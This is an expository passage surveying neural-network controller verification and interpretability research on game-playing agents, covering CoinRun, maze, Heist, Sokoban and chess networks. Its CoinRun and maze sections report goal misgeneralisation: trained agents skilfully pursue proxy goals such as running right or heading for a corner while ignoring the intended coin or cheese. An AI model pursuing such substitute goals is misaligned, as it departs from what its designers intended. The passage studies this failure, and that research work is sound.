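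The boxes grow for two reasons. One is that they don't record how variables depend on each other. Suppose a quantity lies between 4 and 6, and a controller removes half of it at each step. The true range after one step is 2 to 3. But an analysis that records the quantity (4 to 6) and the amount removed (2 to 3) separately gives a range from 4 − 3 = 1 to 6 − 2 = 4. After another step, the true range is 1 to 1.5, but the computed range is −1 to 3.5, and it widens by half at each step.

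The other reason is wrapping. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is about 1.41 times as wide. If the computation replaces the square with this larger one after each turn, then after eight turns the real square is back where it started, but the computed one is 16 times as wide. This is a serious problem for aircraft that keep turning. As in the simulation lemma, small errors accumulate over the horizon, but here they arise even when the equations are exactly right.

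Smaller boxes help but require more computing. Clavière and colleagues fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, assumed equal altitudes, and started the intruder only 8,000 feet away. They divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes and split the difficult ones further. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states and could not tell whether the rest were safe. Safety was hardest to prove when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, where they succeeded for only about 75% of starting states. It was easier to prove for head-on encounters, which were the subject of the property that Katz and colleagues had proved.

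### Larger systems and repairs

Most verification tools still check single outputs. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise methods, which check one decision at a time, from multi-step methods, which follow the policy and environment together. Of the well over a dozen tools and approaches in their overview, only three are multi-step. They warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

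*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces the loss of precision by treating the network and the dynamics as one calculation. Its method, CLIPPER, links copies of both for every time step and bounds the final state directly in terms of the initial one, which preserves many of the connections that boxes lose. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem into smaller cases, by dividing the range of a state variable at any step or by treating a neuron's on and off cases separately.

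Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables, over 10 to 50 steps. The required property is false in four of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight. The number of variables is only part of the difficulty. CLIPPER took half a second on a cruise control system with six variables, but over 14 minutes on a navigation problem with four. It failed on a quadrotor with 12 variables and a spacecraft docking problem with four, as did every other tool in the comparison that supported those problems.

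*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses a failed analysis to repair the controller. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose the same action everywhere in a cell. When the forward analysis reaches a possible collision, ReachECO looks for a different action that leads to a safe continuation. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back a step and tries again. A solver then chooses one action for each affected cell so that the choices satisfy all the repairs together.

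The changes can affect very few cells. Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers of this kind for a version of the docking problem and certified all of them until the spacecraft had docked, over more than 850 steps of analysis. The least safe one needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another controller steered a simulated car past two obstacles without a failure in 1,000 rollouts, yet the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Some of those cells almost never came up in the rollouts, so they may have contained a rare real failure, or the computed sets may have been too large.

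### Were the wrong properties chosen?

A defender of network-level checks could reply that the ACAS Xu proofs failed to rule out collisions only because Katz and colleagues chose the wrong properties, and that with better ones, checking the network's outputs alone would have been enough.

In Kresse and colleagues' cruise control problem, a car must not hit a slower car ahead that keeps a constant speed. A state is recoverable if full braking can still prevent a crash. If the network always responds to a recoverable state with an acceleration that leads to another recoverable state without a crash on the way, then a car that starts in a recoverable state never crashes. This is a condition on single outputs, and a tool like Reluplex could in principle check it.

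However, working out which states are recoverable requires knowing the dynamics. If the car closes on the one ahead at speed v and can brake at a rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to avoid a collision. At 20 metres per second, that is 40 metres on a dry road where it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but 80 metres on a wet road where it can brake only half as hard. A network that starts full braking at 60 metres gives the same outputs on both roads but crashes on the wet one, so the property it is checked against has to change with the road.

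Finding the recoverable states also takes much of the computing time. For cruise control with starting distances of up to 30 metres, ReachECO took an average of 163 seconds when only crashes were marked unsafe in advance and it did not store the unrecoverable states it found. It took 3 seconds when given the exact set of unrecoverable states. Katz and colleagues had recognised in 2017 that their proofs about the networks did not show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. To verify this, they proposed combining the proofs with an existing analysis of aircraft motion that looks for regions where collisions can't occur.

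Engineers could check only that each network agrees with the original table. That check needs no aircraft equations, but only because the table's designers had already used a model of aircraft motion to compute it. Even perfect agreement wouldn't have guaranteed safety, because simulations using the table also produced near-collisions. Clavière and colleagues add that aviation standards normally require engineers to turn a safety requirement for the whole aircraft into a complete specification for each component, but a network's specification is usually only a set of examples. They conclude that engineers should verify the whole system.

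The encounter where the ownship turns into the intruder's path shows why the missing property would be hard to write by hand. None of the 54 right-turn advisories changes the heading by more than 3 degrees, and whether each one is a mistake depends on the speeds and on the advisories that follow.

Some useful properties need only geometry. In the 159-second encounter, the advisory switched from left to right just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the angle in the network's input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Both numbers describe the same direction, so checking that the network gives the same advisory for both could have exposed the flaw without aircraft equations. Bak and Tran still needed the equations to find out whether a flight could reach that point and end in a collision.

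## What did researchers need to know about the game to interpret CoinRun and maze agents?

Bak and Tran found their collisions without interpreting any weights, because they had the equations of the aircraft. Interpretability researchers start with the network instead. Much of their early work on agents used video games, where they also knew the environment completely. They could read the rules, redraw a level and run the agent again. Their explanations therefore mix facts about the network with facts about the game, and separating the two takes some care.

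### Heat maps of Atari agents

Saliency maps were among the first popular ways to explain game-playing agents. To make one, a researcher typically blurs or masks a small patch of the screen, measures how much the network's output changes, and colours the patch accordingly. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) presents these maps for an agent playing Pong, a simple tennis game. While the agent lines up a shot, the maps highlight its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The paper suggests that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability.

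Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents they had trained. They edited the internal state of games in ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games, and let the game render the new screen. Blurring a patch of the screen would have changed the picture without changing the game, and produced images that the game would never render.

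In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top layers. The maps highlighted the area around the tunnel, but the highlight faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. If the agent aims for the tunnel, as the original highlight suggests, the area around it should be highlighted wherever the tunnel is.

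In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, kept resetting it to zero, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died earlier, and the size of the drop depended on the change, but the maps hardly changed. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close to the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

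The maps came from the network, but tunnels, scores and enemies are parts of the game, and the tests changed the game. The Breakout result can still be interpreted in more than one way. If the agent had always dug its tunnels in the same place, it might aim for them in normal play but fail to recognise a tunnel on the other side.

Later work on Pong shows that a sensible-looking map can mislead. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that aims past its opponent. Yet when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so its paddle normally indicates the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports the same kind of shortcut in more games, where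 agents systematically fail on simplified versions of the games they were trained on.

The Pong saliency maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered to the network, but researchers also needed to know how the opponent moves. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods by how faithfully they reflect the network. A more faithful map would still not have shown how the opponent moves.

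### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers studied an agent that played CoinRun by looking at one of its hidden layers as well as at the screen. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs to the right, jumps over lava, dodges enemies and circular saws, and collects a coin at the end of the level. A program generates a new layout for every level. The network receives one small image at a time and has no memory, so the game draws the agent's speed in the top left corner as two grey squares. The network outputs action probabilities and a value. Because the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

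The team chose the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 numbers, or channels, at each position on a grid. Let a stand for all the layer's activations and F(a) for the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The team scored each activation with a method called integrated gradients:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The formula raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's contribution along the way, so the scores sum to F(a) − F(0). Suppose the value rises from 0.80 to 0.95 as one activation goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. If the activation is 2, its gradient is zero, so a plain gradient method would score it zero, but the integral gives it 0.15.

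This still leaves 32 scores at every position. The team ran a few thousand frames through the network and put the scores in a table, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. Because scores can be negative, they separated the positive and negative parts before applying non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table as the product of two much smaller ones with no negative entries. One of these smaller tables lists a few directions, each a fixed mixture of channels, and the other gives the strength of each direction at each position.

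The researchers had to work out what the directions from the factorisation meant. They looked at the parts of the screen where each one was strongest and wrote labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". One direction responded strongly to coins but also to a white square in the top left corner. Someone who didn't know that this square shows the agent's speed could not have made sense of that response.

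The agent failed about one level in 200, and the team could usually explain the failures they examined. In one case, a moving enemy briefly covered a saw while the agent was in mid-air. With no memory of the saw, the agent drifted too far right to avoid it when it reappeared. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump while standing on a box. Pressing "down" on a box also makes the agent step off, and it landed on an enemy. Explaining these failures required both the attributions, which show what the network detected in each frame, and knowledge of the game's rules for jumping, boxes and enemies.

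The team then tested the labels by editing the weights. For a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which removes everything that layer receives along v and leaves the rest alone. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause:

| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
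| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, because each edit mainly increased the kind of death it was expected to increase. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, possibly because enemies can turn round. The edited network was only partly blind to saws, though. When the team made the saws invisible in the game, the original network died on them in 32.2% of levels, which is more often than the edited network did when they were visible, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them.

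Researchers can make the edit using only the weights, but to predict its effect they need to know that saws in the game kill the agent and are often in its way. If saws were harmless, the same edit might not have affected the agent's success.

### Varied levels and readable features

The team found interpretable features only when they trained on many levels. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training environments vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the positions of objects but not the basic rules, and it has only a few visual patterns. The features the team could interpret detected objects.

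To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's main features were interpretable, meaning that a feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value in a way that made sense. The averages are:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
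| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level takes. Interpretable features became common at about the point where the agent could handle new levels, which fits the hypothesis. But the judgements were rough. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and the team stopped collecting judgements once the trend looked clear. They called the hypothesis highly unproven. The measurement also depends on the game, since a feature counts as interpretable only if it matches something a person recognises there.

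### Moving the coin

Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, and the team warned that this makes attributions hard to read. If the value estimate should rise by 2% at the end of a level, the network could add 1% for each object, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. Coins did raise the network's value estimate, but that alone doesn't show that the agent was after coins.

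Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the coin from the end of the level by changing the game. They trained agents on 100,000 levels of a slightly different version of CoinRun, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

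The agent's score can easily hide this, because anything that runs to the right will often bump into the coin. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from being better at staying alive.

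Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent's goal is to run right or to reach the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. But the same network's value estimate was highest just before the wall, and adding a coin to the image didn't discernibly change that estimate. So the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated value had learned different substitutes for the coin. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimate would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

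Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps for the value estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but did not rule out that the coin mattered a little. Moving the coin and making the wall permeable provided much clearer evidence, and neither test required examining the network's internals.

When just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirms the original result and reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

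### Why training could not separate the goals

Training uses only the numerical value of the reward, so if "collect the coin" and "reach the end" give the same rewards in every training rollout, they produce the same weight updates and the same final network. Inspecting the weights therefore can't reveal which goal the designers meant. The weights do determine what the agent will do when the coin is moved, but researchers have to think of testing that case. Observers who infer goals from behaviour face the same ambiguity.

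Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, extend this argument to training sets in which the true goal and a substitute occasionally call for different behavior. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the goals call for different behavior in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once a policy's average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy. For example, if α is 1%, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If the goals then call for different behavior in 90% of later levels, and pursuing the substitute lowers the return by more than 0.8 in each of those, the average loss rises to more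 than 0.72.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the difference between its return and the best possible return on that level. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of its way, so training concentrates on those levels. They prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret stays within ε of the best possible return on any later mix of the same levels. In simulated mazes, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes still failed. The researchers don't have to guess in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn, but they need an environment that can produce levels where that goal and the intended one require different behavior, and a correct reward in those levels.

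Even with both, it is hard to predict which substitute an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. A third agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and earned rewards only for opening chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the last chests. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the inventory display, which are only pictures of keys it already had.

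### Finding the cheese in a maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents, drawn as mice, to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. A little variety in training helped less than in CoinRun, and the agents relied partly on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

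*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Always guessing "cheese" would predict the network's choice correctly 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical formula was right 82.4% of the time, using only the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. All three distances can be measured from the maze alone, though fitting the formula took thousands of rollouts of the network.

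The researchers then examined the network's activations. A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers moved the cheese around a maze and found 11 channels whose active spot moved with it. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's location, but apparently other information too. The result was weaker in a broader test that averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. There, the replacements shifted the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and 0.88% when it was in the same place.

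Changing one activation out of 32,768 was enough to redirect the agent. The researchers chose a square in the maze and set the activation at the matching point in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often walked towards that square instead of the cheese.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct route to a target. Averaged over all the squares of medium-sized mazes, this mean was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. These figures are per move, so they don't measure how often the agent reaches the target. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the route without an error or a pause only 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive after a few mistakes. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network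 must have other ways of tracking cheese.

The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. The same change to a channel could succeed in one maze and fail in another, so a researcher would need to know the maze's layout to predict the result.

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent with vectors they found by editing mazes and measuring how the network's activations changed. One, the "cheese vector", was the difference between the activations for a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, often as if the cheese were invisible, but adding it had no effect. They found a similar vector by redrawing a maze so that its path reached further into the top right. Adding this vector drew the agent towards that corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away.

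Trim and Grayston's later study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), found features for walls and pathways in a maze network, and again found a bias towards the top right corner.

### Several targets in Heist

Not every maze agent has dedicated channels for a target. Researchers later trained a smaller network on Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, each of which opens a lock, and finally a gem. They ran the agent through the same T-shaped maze four times with the same actions, changing only the object at the end. The average activations of the channels rose and fell almost identically in all four runs, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next, but at a different level for each object. The network used the same channels for every target. The researchers didn't find a separate feature for each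 object with sparse autoencoders either.

In ordinary levels the rules force the agent to take the blue key first, so its behaviour there can't show whether it also prefers that key. The researchers therefore built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52% of runs.

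The researchers found the explanation by following the activations through whole games. Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and they rose towards zero each time it collected something. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. Adding a constant everywhere therefore makes the activations look like those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. To test this, the researchers set the activations over three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time, whichever objects the other three contained. The researchers could interpret the jumps in the activations only because they knew when the agent had picked up each key.

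This account does not explain why lowering the activations leads to the red key. The study also covers only one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in its training. Adding a constant reliably redirects the agent, but the researchers could not predict which constant would select which key, so they had to try a range of values and watch where the agent went.

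## How were plans found inside game-playing agents?

The Heist agent's activations marked the parts of the maze it still had to visit, which roughly indicated where it would go. Other researchers looked more specifically for plans, which are sequences of future actions that a network works out before it acts. They found strong evidence of plans in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and of look-ahead in a network that plays chess.

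### Why planning helps in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent walks around a small walled grid and has to get four boxes onto four targets. It can push boxes by walking into them but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there. Unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved, though the game continues. A box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent gets any sign of it. Deciding whether a level of arbitrary size has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect no fast general method for it.

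The Sokoban agents in this section use a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers with 32 channels each, and every channel holds one activation per square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. The layers carry their activations over from one move to the next. Training is model-free, so the agent has no separate world model. Even so, DRC agents play better when they get extra ticks before moving, as we would expect if they were planning.

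### Reading a plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this behaviour comes from planning or from elaborate rules of thumb. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

Bush and colleagues began by guessing what a plan would consist of. A push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, so they expected the network to store its plan square by square. For each square, they chose two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The picture of the board doesn't contain these labels, so they had to let the agent finish each level, then label every earlier position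 with what happened afterwards.

The researchers trained probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for a single square. For comparison, they trained other probes on the raw board, but the activation probes predicted both concepts far better. Adding the surrounding squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes, so the network apparently stores its prediction about a square in that square's activations.

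When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with one arrow missing. They also saw the routes grow over the ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first formed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target.

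These were selected examples, so Bush and colleagues also measured the improvement across 1,000 levels. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each level, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves increasingly well over those ticks. They also found that, during training, the agent began to benefit from thinking time at about the stage when the probes began to work well.

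To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each probe contains a direction in activation space for every label, so they added the "never" direction at squares on the short route and the direction for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels where the agent had two routes to walk and 200 where a box had two routes to its target. As a control, they repeated the experiment with vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

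| Layer edited | Agent rerouted | Control | Box rerouted | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control vectors' success rate was often about 30% but varied widely between sets, so almost any disturbance of the short route can sometimes send the agent the other way. The trained probes' vectors worked much more often, and they changed the decoded plan as well as the route.

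### How the weights build a route

The probes show where the plan is but not how the network constructs it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism for another DRC agent by reading its weights. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many hold parts of the plan directly, so no probe is needed. High activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. They call 59 of the channels path channels, of which 20 represent box movements, 10 represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two different pushes to be made from the same square at different times.

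The network extends the routes using kernels, which are small grids of weights, here 3 × 3, that it applies at every square to compute a new activation from the ones around it. Suppose a box is on square 2 of a row and its target is on square 8, so the box needs a push to the right from each of squares 2 to 7. In an idealised version of the mechanism, the network first activates "box right" on squares 2 and 7, the two ends of the route. One kernel copies activation one square forwards and another copies it one square backwards. Squares 3 and 6 become active next, then 4 and 5, so the route is complete after two applications, whereas extending it from the box alone would have taken five.

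Other kernels pass activation to a channel for a different direction, which makes the route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so the route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Each application of a kernel extends the route by only one square, so long routes take more time to compute. This fits an earlier finding that a DRC agent's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it processes the first image of a level ten times before it moves.

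Walls and targets add negative activations that stop a route from growing into or past them. The same kernels also copy negative values back along a route, which erases a dead end and lets another route grow. In one large level, the route back from the target ran straight up, turned right at a wall and then hit a second wall. A negative activation spread back from the second wall, and the network found the correct turn. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at that wall to be positive, the plan went straight through it.

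Sometimes two routes for the same box both work, and a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one. The short-range channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. In a level with two equally good routes, one took over within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the competing channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

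The network then turns the route into a move. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one "agent down" channel copies the "box down" plan and shifts it up one square. Other channels pick out the part of the plan at the agent's square, and the output layers read the next move from them.

### How much of the play does the account explain?

Taufeeque and colleagues describe a set of mechanisms, not a complete program that could play in the network's place, so we have to judge from several tests how much of the network's behavior those mechanisms explain. In one test, they repeatedly wiped the stored activations of chosen channels, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current picture. Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 path channels picked at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger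 effect isn't only because there are more path channels.

The researchers also tried to change the agent's chosen action at 10,000 moments of play. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked at least 98.9% of the time. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than similar edits with probes (82.5%). Editing the agent channels worked only 53.2% of the time, because these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

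Much of the detail remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves. The correlation between the reconstructed and actual channels was 66.4% for the box channels and 50.8% for the agent channels. They could not interpret 21 channels at all. They also could not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the whole plan. But they found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so the account applies to more than one training run.

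The agent loses 0.1 in reward for every step and usually takes short routes, but its path channels do not record a route's length. The network seems to favour whichever route connects soonest, which is usually a short one. This suggested that the agent could be made to choose a longer route, which nobody would have predicted from watching normal play. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The agent took the long one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one two, it took the short one. Its preference for short routes is thus a by-product of how it searches, much as the CoinRun agent collected the coin as a by-product of running right.

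This account also helped the researchers improve the agent. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on larger boards the activations faded as a route grew longer. The original agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, but larger increases could trap the plan in a loop.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

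In chess, a useful plan also has to allow for an opponent's replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. The full engine searches through many continuations, but they examined only its policy network, which takes in one position and outputs a probability for every legal move. Without the search, any look-ahead must happen inside the network, in a single pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads copy information between squares.

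Leela can play many positions well by rules of thumb, so Jenner and colleagues looked for ones where it probably can't. They took 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself couldn't, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The rook move is the third because Jenner and colleagues count both sides' moves.

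For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a drop of that size takes a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares unrelated to the change or to the first and third moves, chosen separately for each puzzle, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

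One attention head often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's. Removing that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land. Blocking the matching heads this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

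This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because Leela has sacrificed a piece there. The effects are weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues also examined only one line of play per puzzle.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested how far ahead Leela looks. Probes found traces of the seventh move, the player's fourth, but their accuracy was low. The importance of the fifth move varied greatly with the puzzle's pattern of squares. The head that links the third move to the first mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and much less in other patterns. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line.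 Disturbing the squares for one line often made Leela choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Finding a look-ahead mechanism is not enough to predict a network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations directly to the output stage to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer produced the right move but the final output was different. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

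When repeated on these "forgotten puzzles", Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and the link from the third move to the first still mattered. The last layers, however, shifted probability towards safer moves. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 it had solved before, so the weight Leela normally gives to threats sometimes helps it find the right move.

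The override probably comes from the kind of games Leela trained on. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training would therefore have corrected the network if such positions had come up often. Avoiding risk is sensible in ordinary games, and Leela seems to do it even in rare positions where a sacrifice wins. The full engine can still find the forgotten moves given enough search time, so the same network can lead to a missed checkmate or a win, depending on the program around it.

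### Studying an agent as if it were an animal

Sokoban and chess show the agent the whole board. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that see only a small part of their surroundings, using methods from neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid of which the agent sees a 9 × 11 window. Cows provide food but run out where the agent eats them, lakes provide water, and predators chase the agent when they see it. After each death, the agent starts again in a new arena. At each step it receives

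R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)),

where the sign is +1 above the threshold and −1 below it. An agent with all four above 5 earns 0.5 per step, and each one that drops below costs it 0.2. Many ways of living can earn similar rewards, so a rising reward curve shows that the agent is surviving but not how.

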